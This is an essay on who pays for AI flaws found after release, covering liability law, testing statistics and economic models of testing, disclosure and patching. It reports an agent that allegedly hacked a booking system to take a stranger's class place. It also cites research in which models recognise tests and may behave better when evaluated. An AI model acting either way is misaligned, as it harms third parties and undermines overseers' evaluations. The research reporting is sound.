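# Who bears the cost when AI safety problems are found only after deployment

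## What it costs when a flaw is found after release

Developers test AI models before releasing them, but some flaws are found only through use, when people already depend on the system. A flaw is any property of a system that causes or permits harm, whether or not a court would call it a defect. For example, a chatbot might occasionally give dangerous medical advice, or a coding agent might sometimes delete the wrong files. When a flaw is found after release, someone has to pay for the damage, the repair and the interruption, and who pays affects how hard anyone looks for flaws beforehand.

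A flaw found after release can involve four parties. The developer trains the model and decides when to release it. The deployer uses the model in its own product, service or decisions, as a bank does when it runs its helpline on another company's model. The user types the question or gives the agent its task. A third party suffers harm from the system without having bought it or chosen to use it. One company can fill two of these roles, as OpenAI does by training the models behind ChatGPT and running ChatGPT itself. Third parties can be harmed in ordinary settings. The Axios article *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes an Australian who asked an AI agent for a place in a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and took someone else's place.

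### The costs, and who pays them

| Cost | What it includes | Who usually pays first |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Injury, lost money, deleted data, distress | The user or a third party |
| Detection and investigation | Noticing a pattern, reproducing the failure, finding its cause | The developer and the deployer, sometimes outside researchers |
| Repair or withdrawal | Retraining, new filters, going back to an older model, switching the system off | Whoever runs the model |
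| Disruption | Work that stops, or that people must redo, when the system changes or disappears | Deployers and users |
| Compensation and legal expense | Damages, settlements, lawyers' fees, the time of everyone involved | The party the victim sues, and the victim, who has legal costs too |

Adding up the rows would count some losses twice, because compensation only moves a loss from the victim to somebody else. Legal expenses do add to the total, and they are large. In *Liability for Accidents*, the economist Steven Shavell (2008) cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar a victim receives. At that rate, a fully compensated harm of $1 million costs society at least $2 million, including administrative costs. The estimates cover accidents in general and are about two decades old, so they are only a rough guide to AI cases.

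Disruption is easy to overlook because nobody is billed for it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that applications in healthcare, finance and education now rely on a small number of models, so a fault in one model can spread to every application built on it. The report adds that problems are hard to fix after deployment because the fix interrupts operations. A developer that suddenly changes a model's behaviour may protect users from one flaw but break the software of deployers who relied on the old behaviour.

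The party that pays first is often not the one that pays in the end. Under the EU's new product liability law, a firm that has compensated a victim can pursue the other firms liable for the same damage, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products* (2024). If a hospital compensates a patient injured by an AI system's advice, the developer may therefore end up paying. The developer's insurer may cover the payment and recover the money through premiums, or the developer may raise its prices, so that many customers each pay slightly more. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, notes that this ability to spread losses through insurance or across all buyers was one of the reasons American courts gave for making manufacturers pay. If nobody compensates the patient, the patient bears the loss, or part of it passes to a public health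 service or social security, and so to taxpayers.

A developer can also lose money through lower prices before any harm happens. Shavell argues that customers who know exactly how risky a product is will pay less for a riskier one, which gives the maker a reason to improve it even without the courts. This does not work well for undiscovered flaws, because customers cannot know about them either and can at best judge the developer's general record. It does not work at all for risks to third parties, who pay nothing for the product.

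### Why testing misses flaws

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. If a failure occurs in a fraction *r* of conversations, and the conversations are independent of each other, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* test conversations is

1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

A failure that occurs once in a million conversations has about a 1% chance of appearing in 10,000 test conversations. After release, at 100 million conversations a day, it would happen about 100 times a day. To have a 95% chance of catching it before release, the developer would need to run about three million test conversations and have every answer checked.

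By the same formula, ten thousand test conversations without a failure are good evidence only that the true failure rate is below roughly 3 in 10,000. At 100 million conversations a day, a rate just under that would still produce nearly 30,000 failures daily. That volume is realistic. ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, and a conversation usually has several messages. Test sets typically hold only hundreds to thousands of queries, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025).

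Rare failures can also stay hidden after release. Someone who has ten conversations a day would encounter the one-in-a-million failure about once every 270 years on average, so each victim sees an isolated oddity. Usually only the developer or a large deployer can look across enough conversations to see a pattern, and until one of them does, the harm accumulates at 100 cases a day.

All of this assumes that test conversations resemble real ones, which is optimistic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, lists three common problems: test suites cover too few uses, their prompts don't represent what people actually ask, and models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. When the researchers asked a model to tell test transcripts from real traffic, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts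 in every group of traditional tests, but only about 5% of real conversations. A model that can tell the difference may behave better in tests than in real use. Benchmarks can also miss flaws. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same.

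Williams and colleagues tested a better way to forecast misbehaviour. They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and had the new model write the next reply. Their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates seen after release. But they expected to detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred in at least about 0.003% of traffic, which is 3,000 cases a day at 100 million daily conversations. One forecast was also far too low. They predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4 using its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, and the real rate was 35.2. They attribute most of that error to differences between the simulated and real environments, which engineers can probably reduce. Limited sample size is a harder problem, and they accept that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations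 would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

Jones and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, tried to overcome the sample-size limit by extrapolation. They estimated how likely each test prompt was to produce a bad answer over many attempts, rather than recording only whether it produced one. The highest of these probabilities rise fairly regularly as the number of prompts grows, so a curve fitted to the ten worst prompts in a small test can be extended to a much larger deployment. Using 900 prompts to forecast the worst case among 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the truth in 86% of their forecasts about misuse. This is more useful than a clean test result that gives no number, but it is still a wide margin for a release decision. The method also depends on real users asking the same sort of thing as the testers.

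### Repair depends on who holds the model

How hard a flaw is to repair depends heavily on how the developer released the model. A hosted model runs on servers that its provider controls, so the provider can retrain it, put a filter in front of it or withdraw it for everyone at once. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

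Bengio and colleagues call the release of weights irreversible for this reason. Hosting sites can take the files down, which stops casual downloaders, but copies survive on private machines and other sites. Companies that have built the model into their own products also inherit its flaws. Each company has to learn of the problem and pay to repair its own system, and some will never hear about it.

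Open weights also have advantages. They let more outside researchers examine a model, which makes it more likely, though not certain, that someone will find a flaw. A deployer that runs its own copy also isn't subject to a provider's sudden changes, so it can choose when to deal with the disruption.

The EU's 2024 directive on *liability for defective products* treats a product as within its manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a commercial product, the company can be liable for the software's defects, but the original author is not. Whether an open-weight model qualifies for the exemption depends on its licence and on how its developer makes money from it.

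### Liability and the share of harm borne

A victim can shift a loss onto someone else under one of two basic rules. Under strict liability, whoever caused the harm pays for it, however careful they were, while under negligence they pay only if they failed to take reasonable care. Shavell writes that negligence is the usual rule and that strict liability applies mainly to especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

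Product liability falls between negligence and strict liability. The victim must normally show that the product was defective, even though people often call this liability strict. American law, according to Sharkey, recognises a manufacturing defect (the item differs from its blueprint), a design defect (the blueprint itself is unreasonably dangerous) and a failure to warn of a risk that is not obvious. To judge a design, most US courts weigh the product's risks against its benefits, which looks much like negligence. Since every copy of a model is normally identical, most arguments about AI are likely to concern design and warnings. Under the EU directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive covers software, including AI systems that run in the cloud, and applies to products placed on the market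 after 9 December 2026.

Whether courts apply negligence or strict liability matters a lot for rare flaws. If a developer ran 10,000 test conversations, as a careful developer would have, it probably wasn't negligent in missing a one-in-a-million failure, and the victim bears the loss. Under strict liability, the developer pays anyway. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that US courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if the courts regard AI as socially useful.

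Whichever rule applies, the party that could have prevented a harm seldom pays for all of it. The share it does end up paying for is the share of harm borne, written *s*. Shavell's model shows why this number matters. Let *x* be what a firm spends on care, *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, and *h* the harm. Society does best when *x* + *p*(*x*)*h* is as small as possible. A strictly liable firm that pays only a share of the harm minimises something else:

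*x* + *s* · *p*(*x*)*h*

Society gains from another dollar spent on care whenever it prevents more than a dollar of expected harm. A firm that bears only a share *s* of that harm gains only if the dollar prevents more than 1/*s* dollars of it. If *s* = ¼, the firm stops spending when its next dollar would still prevent almost four dollars of harm. This can happen without anyone at the firm being reckless, because the firm is responding to its own costs.

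Negligence works a little differently. A firm that meets the standard of care pays no damages, so it has a strong reason to comply even when *s* is somewhat below 1. If *s* falls far enough, though, being careless and paying the occasional judgment costs less than taking care. Negligence can also miss conduct that courts find hard to assess. Shavell's examples are how much of an activity a firm undertakes and how it conducts research, and a developer's decision about how widely to release a model is arguably of the same kind.

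Several things lower *s* for AI. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a thief who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which system. *Liability Rules and Standards* (US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, 2024) makes the same point about discrimination in hiring and lending. If half of all victims realise that an AI system harmed them, and half of those can prove it, *s* is ¼ even when every successful claimant gets full damages.

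In principle, courts could correct for this with Shavell's remedy. If a firm pays for only a fraction *q* of the harms it causes, the court multiplies damages by 1/*q*, here by four. But the court has to know *q*, and the firm has to have the money. A firm that cannot pay the full damages is judgment-proof, and raising the award beyond its assets gives it no further incentive to prevent harm. Van der Merwe and colleagues think this is a serious weakness of relying on lawsuits to prevent catastrophes.

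According to Bengio and colleagues, companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. For example, if a flaw costs a million people $5 each, the total harm is $5 million, but no one will sue over $5 unless the victims can combine their claims. Shavell shows that victims may not sue even when the precaution would have cost a hundredth of the harm. Delay matters because claims expire. Under the EU directive, they generally expire ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

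Pure economic loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves trigger liability under the EU directive, although other laws may cover them. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan argues that US courts should extend negligence to economic and emotional injury when a model behaves much as a human wrongdoer would. The withdrawal of a separate EU proposal, the AI Liability Directive, left gaps that Jahangir (2026) discusses with the MEP Brando Benifei in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. In October 2026 European lawmakers were split over whether to bring such rules back, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

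## Economic models of testing before release

The share of harm that a developer bears affects both whether it looks for flaws and how readily it fixes the ones it knows about. A developer pays for a test whatever the result, and recovers the money only if the test finds a flaw that would have cost the developer much more after release than it costs to fix before release.

### A worked example

Suppose a test costs $2 million and always finds a certain flaw if the model has it. There is a 10% chance that the model has the flaw, which would do $50 million of harm after release and would cost $3 million to fix before release. Assume also that without the test, all the harm happens before anyone can react, although in practice repair after release would often prevent some of it.

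The value of the test to society, in millions of dollars, is the chance of a flaw multiplied by the saving from fixing it:

0.1 × (50 − 3) = 4.7

This is more than twice what the test costs. A developer that bears only a share *s* of the harm tests only if

0.1 × (50*s* − 3) > 2

This requires *s* to be above 46%. If the developer already knew about the flaw, it would fix it whenever 50*s* was more than 3, which means *s* above 6%. So a developer that bears 30% of the harm, for example, will fix a flaw that somebody reports but won't pay to look for one. It could still truthfully claim to fix every serious problem it learns about.

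In general, if a test costs *T*, a flaw exists with probability *q*, the repair costs *R* and the harm is *H*, the developer tests when *s* is greater than

(*R* + *T*/*q*) / *H*

The term *T*/*q* is the average spending on tests for each flaw found. Here it is $20 million, far more than the $3 million repair. The threshold moves a lot when the assumptions change:

| Change to the example | Society's net gain from testing | Share of harm above which the developer tests |
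|---|---|---|
| None | $2.7 million | 46% |
| The test costs $1 million | $3.7 million | 26% |
| The flaw would do $200 million of harm | $17.7 million | 11.5% |
| The chance of a flaw is 5% | $0.35 million | 86% |
| The test finds the flaw only 60% of the time | $0.82 million | 73% |

The last two rows are probably closer to AI than the first, since pre-release tests often miss rare failures. Developers are least likely to be able to pay in full for very large harms, so the $200 million row is less encouraging than it looks. If the delay from testing also loses the developer $1 million in sales to a rival, the threshold rises from 46% to 66%, even though the customers who switch may lose very little.

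*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) finds a similar gap in a more general economic model. A developer chooses how far to go beyond existing technology, and the further it goes, the less anyone knows about the possible harm. It can then release the system to everyone or try it on a small group first. Because customers pay less for a riskier system, the developer takes account of the risk to them, but it ignores the harm to everyone else, except the small part it suffers itself.

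In the model by Guerreiro and colleagues, immediate release is best for both the developer and society when uncertainty is low, and both prefer a trial when it is very high. At intermediate levels, the developer releases to everyone even though society would gain from a trial. Making the developer pay for all the harm removes this disagreement, but some of it returns if payments are capped at the developer's revenue. Society may also want a more ambitious system than the developer would build, because the system can be dropped after a trial if it turns out badly. The main version of the model assumes that a tiny trial reveals as much as a full release, which is doubtful for failures that occur once in a million conversations. An appendix allows larger trials to be more informative.

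### Strict liability and negligence

Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, compared how strict liability and negligence affect a firm's decision to investigate a risk. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, summarise the finding that strict liability leads firms to gather the right amount of information and take the right amount of care, while the effect of negligence depends on the details of the rule.

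Under strict liability, the developer's calculation in the example is the same as society's if *s* is 1. This depends on the developer paying in full and on the test giving a clear answer. *Regulation and responsible innovation*, by Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, reviews later work on this point, including a 2017 study by Friehe and Schulte that found inefficiencies when a firm's investigation may be inconclusive.

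Under negligence, the developer's incentive to test depends on what the court examines. If the court asks only whether the developer fixed the flaws it knew about, a developer that never tested owes no damages. Testing would cost it $2 million, plus $3 million if it found the flaw, without reducing the damages it owes. If the court treats skipping a worthwhile test as careless, a developer that doesn't test expects to pay 0.1 × $50 million = $5 million in damages. Testing and fixing costs $2.3 million on average, so the developer tests.

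Negligence liability can also lead firms to investigate too much, according to a 1992 paper by Kaplow and Shavell that Bajtelsmit and Thistle discuss. A firm that knows exactly how dangerous its product is can take the precautions a court would require and pay nothing for accidents that still happen. Part of its gain from investigating comes from leaving those losses with the victims, which doesn't benefit society.

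Insurance can weaken the incentive to investigate under either rule. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that a cautious firm may turn down even free information about its own risk. While it doesn't know its risk, it can buy cover at a price based on the average risk. If it investigates, it may learn that its activity is unusually dangerous and expensive to insure. The information would also help the firm take better precautions, but sometimes that benefit is worth less to it than the certainty of paying the average price.

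When tests are unreliable, negligence encourages testing more than strict liability does. With the test that finds the flaw only 60% of the time, a strictly liable developer still pays for the flaws the test misses, so it tests only if *s* is above 73%. Under negligence, if courts accept the test as reasonable care, the developer pays nothing for missed flaws, so it tests whenever *s* is above about 44%.

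Ramakrishnan makes a related argument about catastrophes that would bankrupt a developer. In one of his examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets might cause $200 billion of damage. A basic safety programme costs $10 million and cuts the risk from 2% to 1%. An advanced one costs $50 million and cuts it to 0.5%, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and cuts it to 0.1%.

Under strict liability, the developer can lose only its $5 billion. Including the expected loss, the basic programme costs it $60 million and the advanced programme $75 million. The developer therefore chooses the basic programme, although the advanced one would prevent another $1 billion of expected damage for an extra $40 million. Under negligence, a court might accept the advanced programme as reasonable care. The developer would then pay $50 million for that programme and face no liability, so it would choose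 the advanced one.

Ramakrishnan thinks negligence also gives a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive programme, but on these figures it isn't strong enough. If the court insisted on the $200 million programme, the developer would do better to run the basic one and risk bankruptcy, at an expected cost of $60 million. The comprehensive programme is the best of the three for society, so negligence reduces the problem of judgment-proof developers without solving it.

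A court also has to decide whether to judge a design by what was known at the time of sale or by what is known at trial. A design that looked reasonable when it was sold may look reckless once the flaw is known. Some legal systems have a development-risk defence, which frees a producer from liability if the science of the time could not have revealed the defect. Ben-Shahar surveyed the economics of such questions, including unforeseeable harm, in *Causation and Forseeability* (1997), and examined the use of later knowledge in *Should Products Liability Be Based on Hindsight?* (1998).

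In the example, a developer judged by hindsight can't escape liability by pointing out that nobody had found the flaw, so it has a reason to run the $2 million test. If no test available at the time could have found the flaw, judging by hindsight adds $5 million to the developer's expected costs without making any existing test more useful. The developer may raise its price or release the model less widely in response.

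Liability judged in hindsight can still encourage research into better tests. Under a development-risk defence, a developer has less reason to do such research, because a better test could reveal defects it would otherwise be excused for missing. This matters more when the developer strongly influences what the science of the time can reveal. AI developers do, since much of the expertise and most of the access to the newest models are inside their companies.

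### When a firm must publish its results

Requiring firms to publish their test results lets buyers avoid unsafe products, but it also gives firms less reason to look for dangers.

*Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985), by Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite, analyzes the case where testing is free. If firms may keep their results secret, buyers assume that a silent firm is hiding a bad result, since it could have tested at no cost. If firms must disclose their results, a law-abiding firm that publishes nothing can't have tested. It can therefore skip testing without seeming to hide anything. Whether it does so depends on how much it would gain from a good result and lose from a bad one.

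In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) assume that testing is costly and that the cost varies by firm. Buyers can't tell whether a firm that discloses nothing has a bad result or no result, so they think less of it but don't assume the worst, which protects firms that hide bad results.

For example, suppose half of all products are safe and half are risky. A firm earns $10 million if buyers know that its product is safe, $2 million if they know that it is risky, and $5.2 million if they know that nobody has tested it. If firms must disclose test results, a firm that tests has an even chance of earning $10 million or $2 million, which averages $6 million. This is $0.8 million more than it would earn without testing, so it will pay at most that much for the test.

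Without the duty, a silent firm might earn $4 million, because buyers suspect that some silent firms are hiding bad results. A firm that tests earns $10 million if the result is good and $4 million if it hides a bad one. The average is $7 million, $3 million more than it would earn by staying silent without testing. Being able to hide a bad result makes the same test almost four times as valuable to the firm.

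Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either voluntary or mandatory disclosure of test results can be better for society. When disclosure is voluntary, firms test more and publish more good results, but buyers never see the bad ones. Mandatory disclosure gives buyers everything that firms know, but firms know less because they test less.

The main analysis assumes that buyers can only choose whether to buy. In practice, a deployer that knows about a flaw can add checks or keep the model away from risky tasks, so hiding test results does more damage than the main analysis implies. The analysis also leaves out the effect on third parties, who don't buy the product.

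Liability changes the result only if it is strict. Under a negligence rule, firms in this analysis take enough care to avoid paying damages, so victims still bear the remaining harm and buyers still care about risk. Under strict liability, buyers expect full compensation and ignore the published results, so a duty to disclose doesn't discourage testing. This depends on compensation being complete, which it seldom is.

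Polinsky and Shavell add that if a government could dictate exactly how much firms test, it should also require disclosure, because firms could no longer avoid bad results by not testing. Regulators rarely know enough to set testing requirements this precisely. One of Polinsky and Shavell's examples is a US rule that required bicycle manufacturers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one.

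### A regulator that can act only after release

Figueroa and colleagues studied a firm that faces a regulator as well as customers. The firm has limited staff and equipment, so any it uses to study harm are unavailable for product development. They mention an OpenAI team on long-term risks that was supposed to get 20% of the company's computing resources. OpenAI never provided the resources and later disbanded the team.

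Their analysis runs as follows:

1. The firm spends a fraction *p* of its resources on harm research and the rest on development. The more it spends on research, the less likely it is to produce a working product. With probability *p*, the research reveals the size of the harm, *h*, to everyone.
2. If development succeeds, the firm puts the product on the market. The product brings the firm a profit π and brings consumers a benefit *V*, minus the harm.
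3. If the harm is known, the regulator either bans the product or allows it and fines the firm. The fine goes to consumers and can't exceed the profit.
4. If the harm is unknown, the regulator can investigate, and a better chance of an answer costs more. It can also try to ban the product as a precaution, though courts or politicians may stop it. It can't impose a fine without evidence of harm.

Society gains from the product if *h* is less than π + *V*. The regulator cares about consumers and ignores the firm's profit, so without fines it would ban some products that benefit society. Fines correct this by transferring part of the profit to consumers, which gives the regulator a reason to allow profitable products. If lawmakers also set the regulator's budget and its power to impose precautionary bans, they can get it to make the best decisions for society, but the firm then spends nothing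 on harm research.

For example, let π and *V* both equal 1, so that the product is worth having if *h* is below 2. Suppose first that the expected harm is 1.5. If nobody knows the exact harm, the best policy is to allow the product, and the firm keeps its whole profit. If the firm's research showed that *h* was 1.4, the regulator would allow the product only with a fine of at least 0.4. If *h* were 2.5, the regulator would ban it. If *h* were 0.5, the firm would gain nothing from showing this, because it could sell the product anyway.

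Now suppose the expected harm is 2.5. The best policy is to ban the product unless someone shows that it is less harmful than expected. This would give the firm a strong reason to investigate if it could keep its profit. But a regulator that ignores profits undervalues discovering that a product is worth keeping, and it will investigate enough only if it can take the firm's entire profit as a fine when it allows the product. The firm would then make no money from selling, even with permission.

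Lawmakers can give the firm a reason to do research, but only by making the regulator's decisions worse. They can allow precautionary bans while keeping fines below the firm's profit and limiting the regulator's budget. The firm then investigates to avoid an unjustified ban. Even this does not work if the expected harm is no greater than *V*, because the regulator would allow the product without any evidence.

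Figueroa and colleagues calculated examples with π and *V* equal to 1. With an expected harm of 1.49, the firm would ideally spend 40% of its resources on harm research, but the best achievable rules lead it to spend nothing. At 1.65, the ideal is 43% and the best achievable rules lead it to spend 38%. They chose the inputs for illustration, so the sudden jump in spending under the best achievable rules is more informative than the exact percentages. Below some level of expected harm, getting the firm to investigate isn't worth the damage to regulation.

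Competition makes each firm do less research into harm. When two firms compete for the whole market, a firm that moves resources into this research is more likely to lose, but there are also two firms that might discover the harm. In one example, a monopolist would devote 47.5% of its resources to harm research. If the better-resourced product nearly always wins, two competing firms do none. If luck plays a large part in who wins, each devotes about 29%, and the chance that at least one discovers the harm is about 50%, slightly higher than with the monopolist.

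This benefit of competition depends on one firm's research revealing the harm of the other's product. That is plausible for a weakness common to most AI models, but not for a flaw caused by one developer's training data. The example also assumes that firms earn more when the harm is known, which isn't true under the policies that make the regulator's decisions ideal.

The analysis is limited mainly by its focus on products that are hard to modify once someone has identified the harm, such as asbestos, lead paint and tobacco. Through research, the firm learns how harmful the product is but not how to make a safer one. In the worked example at the start, by contrast, the entire value of the test comes from the $3 million fix. Many AI flaws can be fixed, especially in hosted models, so developers have a reason to investigate that the analysis leaves out. The analysis fits better when a system's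 danger is hard to separate from its usefulness, as when a model that is good at programming is also good at hacking.

Two other assumptions matter for AI: that the product does no harm while the regulator investigates, and that the firm can't conceal what it finds. Figueroa and colleagues also warn that technologies that suddenly gain abilities as they get bigger may not satisfy one of the model's mathematical conditions, in which case there could be several stable outcomes instead of one.

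### Whether the threat of lawsuits discourages testing

Ramakrishnan argues that lawsuits can also make AI developers reluctant to investigate. Thorough testing creates a written record, which may help a developer show that it took care but may also help a victim prove that the model caused the harm and that the developer knew about the danger. Ignoring a known danger can lead to punitive damages, which a court adds to compensation to punish the defendant.

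Fear of bad publicity and lawsuits discourages companies from looking for problems. Car and chemical manufacturers have the same incentive not to look, but regulators can order them to test their products or report dangers. Ramakrishnan sees no comparable system for AI, though he notes that California and New York have passed laws requiring frontier developers to adopt safety protocols against catastrophic misbehaviour.

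A variation on the worked example shows how this could change a decision. Suppose the $3 million fix prevents only $40 million of the $50 million harm, and the developer bears 60% of whatever harm occurs. Without the test, the developer expects to pay $3 million. With the test, it expects to pay $2.9 million, including the test, the possible fix and its share of the remaining harm. Testing saves it $100,000, so it tests. If courts then add punitive damages worth half the compensation because the developer knew about the remaining danger, its expected cost with the test rises to $3.2 million and it chooses not to test, even though the test is still worth $3.7 million to society.

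A court can find a developer negligent for failing to test, so a developer may not escape liability by staying ignorant of its model's risks. Early lawsuits partly support this. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation of GPT-4o into a week. In its answer to the complaint, OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly before release. Both sides treat testing as evidence of care. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which a developer argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent.

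A victim who proves that a developer should have tested must also show that testing would have prevented the injury. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that this will be difficult with systems as opaque as AI models. Ramakrishnan answers that courts often relax this requirement when it would be unfair to victims. For example, when a manufacturer fails to give a warning, a court may presume that the victim would have followed it.

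Whether courts do the same for missing tests could matter a lot. With the test that finds the flaw 60% of the time, a developer that must pay for every injury after skipping the test will run it if *s* is above about 44%. If the developer pays only where the test would have found the flaw, the threshold rises to 73%, the same as under strict liability, and negligence loses its advantage for unreliable tests.

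The reply is also weaker for new kinds of flaw. A court can compare a developer's tests with those of its competitors and ask why the developer left one out. It is much less likely to blame a developer for failing to invent a test that nobody was using. A cautious legal department might therefore recommend running all the standard tests, keeping good records of them, and avoiding open-ended searches for unfamiliar problems. Those searches are the most likely to find the poorly understood risks that worry Ramakrishnan most.

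Ramakrishnan considers strict liability a partial solution at best. Evidence that a developer knew about a danger could still lead to punitive damages or make a jury more generous. Evidence about what caused the harm would cost the developer even more, because a victim could win without showing fault.

His example is the choice between releasing a model's weights and hosting it. A cyberattack is harder to trace to an open-weight model, because the provider of a hosted model can keep logs. Under either rule, developers therefore have a reason to release the weights, which is the riskier choice. Under negligence, a jury can at least hold that choice against them.

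The argument rests mainly on legal reasoning and experience with toxic substances, so it doesn't establish how much testing AI developers avoid. They probably avoid little testing for flaws that are cheap to fix and that competitors already test for, since finding these saves money and provides a defence. They are likely to avoid more testing for flaws they don't know how to fix. Ramakrishnan proposes a legal duty to investigate such flaws, with independent experts or officials given the power to check that developers comply.

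## Economic models of releasing early and repairing later

In the worked example, all the harm happens before anyone can react, but the provider of a hosted model can often react within days or weeks. Finding a flaw after release can then cost society less than testing for it beforehand, although the people harmed in the meantime may get none of the saving.

### The worked example with a later repair

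Keep the $2 million test, the 10% chance of a flaw and the $3 million repair. Suppose the flaw does $500,000 of harm a day for 100 days if nobody fixes it, which adds up to the same $50 million. The developer notices the flaw and repairs the model after 30 days, so the harm stops at $15 million. The repair costs the same whenever it happens, so the early test saves only the harm, in millions of dollars:

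0.1 × 15 = 1.5

This is less than the test's $2 million cost. The table shows the average costs for a developer that bears 30% of the harm.

| Average cost, $ million | Test before release | Repair after release |
|---|---|---|
| Test | 2.00 | 0 |
| Repair | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Harm the developer pays for | 0 | 0.45 |
| Harm left with victims | 0 | 1.05 |
| Total | 2.30 | 1.80 |

On average, skipping the test saves society $0.5 million, because the developer saves $1.55 million and the victims lose $1.05 million. If the flaw exists, the victims lose $10.5 million. Requiring the developer to compensate them in full would shift these losses to the developer, but in this case the developer would still skip the test because it would come out $0.5 million ahead.

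The result depends on how fast the developer notices the flaw. If it takes more than 40 days, the harm passes $20 million and the test becomes worth buying. Noticing could easily take longer than that if each user sees the failure only once in a lifetime. The repair costs $3 million and prevents $35 million of harm, so a developer that bears less than about 9% of that harm would leave the flaw in place even after noticing it.

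With an open-weight model, a published fix helps only if people install it. If nobody does, the harm is again $50 million. The developer pays $3 million for the repair either way, so the early test saves 0.1 × $50 million = $5 million. If some people install the fix, the test is still worth its cost unless the fix reaches the copies responsible for about 86% of the harm.

### Selling first and fixing later

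Software companies have released products early and repaired them later for decades. Arora, Caulkins and Telang modelled the practice in *Sell First, Fix Later* (2006). A patch costs about the same to write however many people use it, and copying it costs almost nothing. A $3 million patch costs $30 per user if there are 100,000 users, and 3 cents per user if there are 100 million. A vendor with a large market therefore has a reason to release early with more bugs and patch later, which a maker of physical goods lacks because it has to repair every unit separately.

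Surprisingly, a software monopolist in the model releases its product later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. This seems to be because a monopolist keeps its price up by selling to fewer people. A patch is therefore worth less to the monopolist than it would be to society, so the monopolist fixes more bugs before release.

The leading AI developers compete closely with each other, and fear of losing customers to a rival gives them a reason to hurry that a monopolist lacks. AI repairs also have more side effects than ordinary patches, since retraining a model can change behaviour that deployers rely on. For these reasons, the result doesn't establish that AI developers release too late. But it is still useful because it means a buggy early release isn't by itself evidence that a company neglected society's interests.

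*Patching the Cloud* (2015) finds that a vendor that hosts software for its customers does best by releasing it earlier and with more defects than one that ships copies, and by patching a smaller proportion of those defects. The hosting vendor also makes a larger profit, even though it bears more of the cost of defects itself. One plausible explanation is that customers will pay for software sooner if somebody else deals with its faults, which makes delay more expensive for the vendor.

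This finding complicates the idea that raising a developer's share of the harm leads it to look for flaws earlier. In the worked example, a larger share always makes the test more attractive, because nothing else changes. Hosting changes who bears the cost of defects, but also what customers will pay and how easily the vendor can make repairs. The finding concerns defect costs that fall on vendors and their customers, and it can't safely be extended to third-party harm. Even for customers, the outcome isn't necessarily bad, since the hosting vendor may end up with fewer remaining defects than would be efficient.

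### Buybacks and the duty to warn

Patches don't help when the only remedy is to stop using the product. Spier (2011), in *Product Safety, Buybacks and the Post-Sale Duty to Warn*, studied a manufacturer that learns how dangerous its product is only after selling it. One of Spier's cases is a small gas grill that the retailer Williams-Sonoma sold until 2000, when two customers reported that they couldn't turn off the gas. The company contacted nearly 1,000 buyers and offered each a $200 refund and a $50 gift certificate, and all but two of the grills came back. BernzOMatic had less success with a gas heater that had killed almost forty people. It offered $250 for heaters that had cost $35, but more than 7,000 of the 40,000 remained in use.

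In Spier's model, customers differ in how much they value the product, and only they know how much. The firm learns the average harm per unit, *h*, and would have to pay a fixed cost to contact everyone. Ideally, customers who value the product at less than *h* would stop using it and the rest would keep using it. If the firm has no liability, it has no reason to tell anyone.

Strict liability gives it a reason, but creates a different problem. Customers who expect full compensation for any injury have no reason to stop, so the firm must pay them to. If it offers a price *p*, a fraction *G*(*p*) of customers accept. Raising the offer brings in a few more customers, but the firm then pays the higher price to everyone who would have accepted the lower one. Its best offer satisfies

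(*h* − *p*) · *g*(*p*) = *G*(*p*)

where *g*(*p*) is the rate at which acceptances rise with the price. The left side can be positive only if *p* is less than *h*, so the offer is always below the harm that a returned unit would have caused.

Suppose customers' valuations are spread evenly between $20 and $100, and each unit will do $60 of harm on average. The firm's most profitable buyback offer is $40. A quarter of customers accept, although half of all customers value the product at less than $60 and should stop using it. The firm saves $20 on each returned unit, or $5 per customer across the whole customer base. Society gains $7.50 per customer because those who accept also benefit. If contacting people costs $6 per customer, the firm won't offer the buyback, even though society would gain from it, and everyone keeps using the product. The example illustrates Spier's result that buyback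 offers are both too low and too rare.

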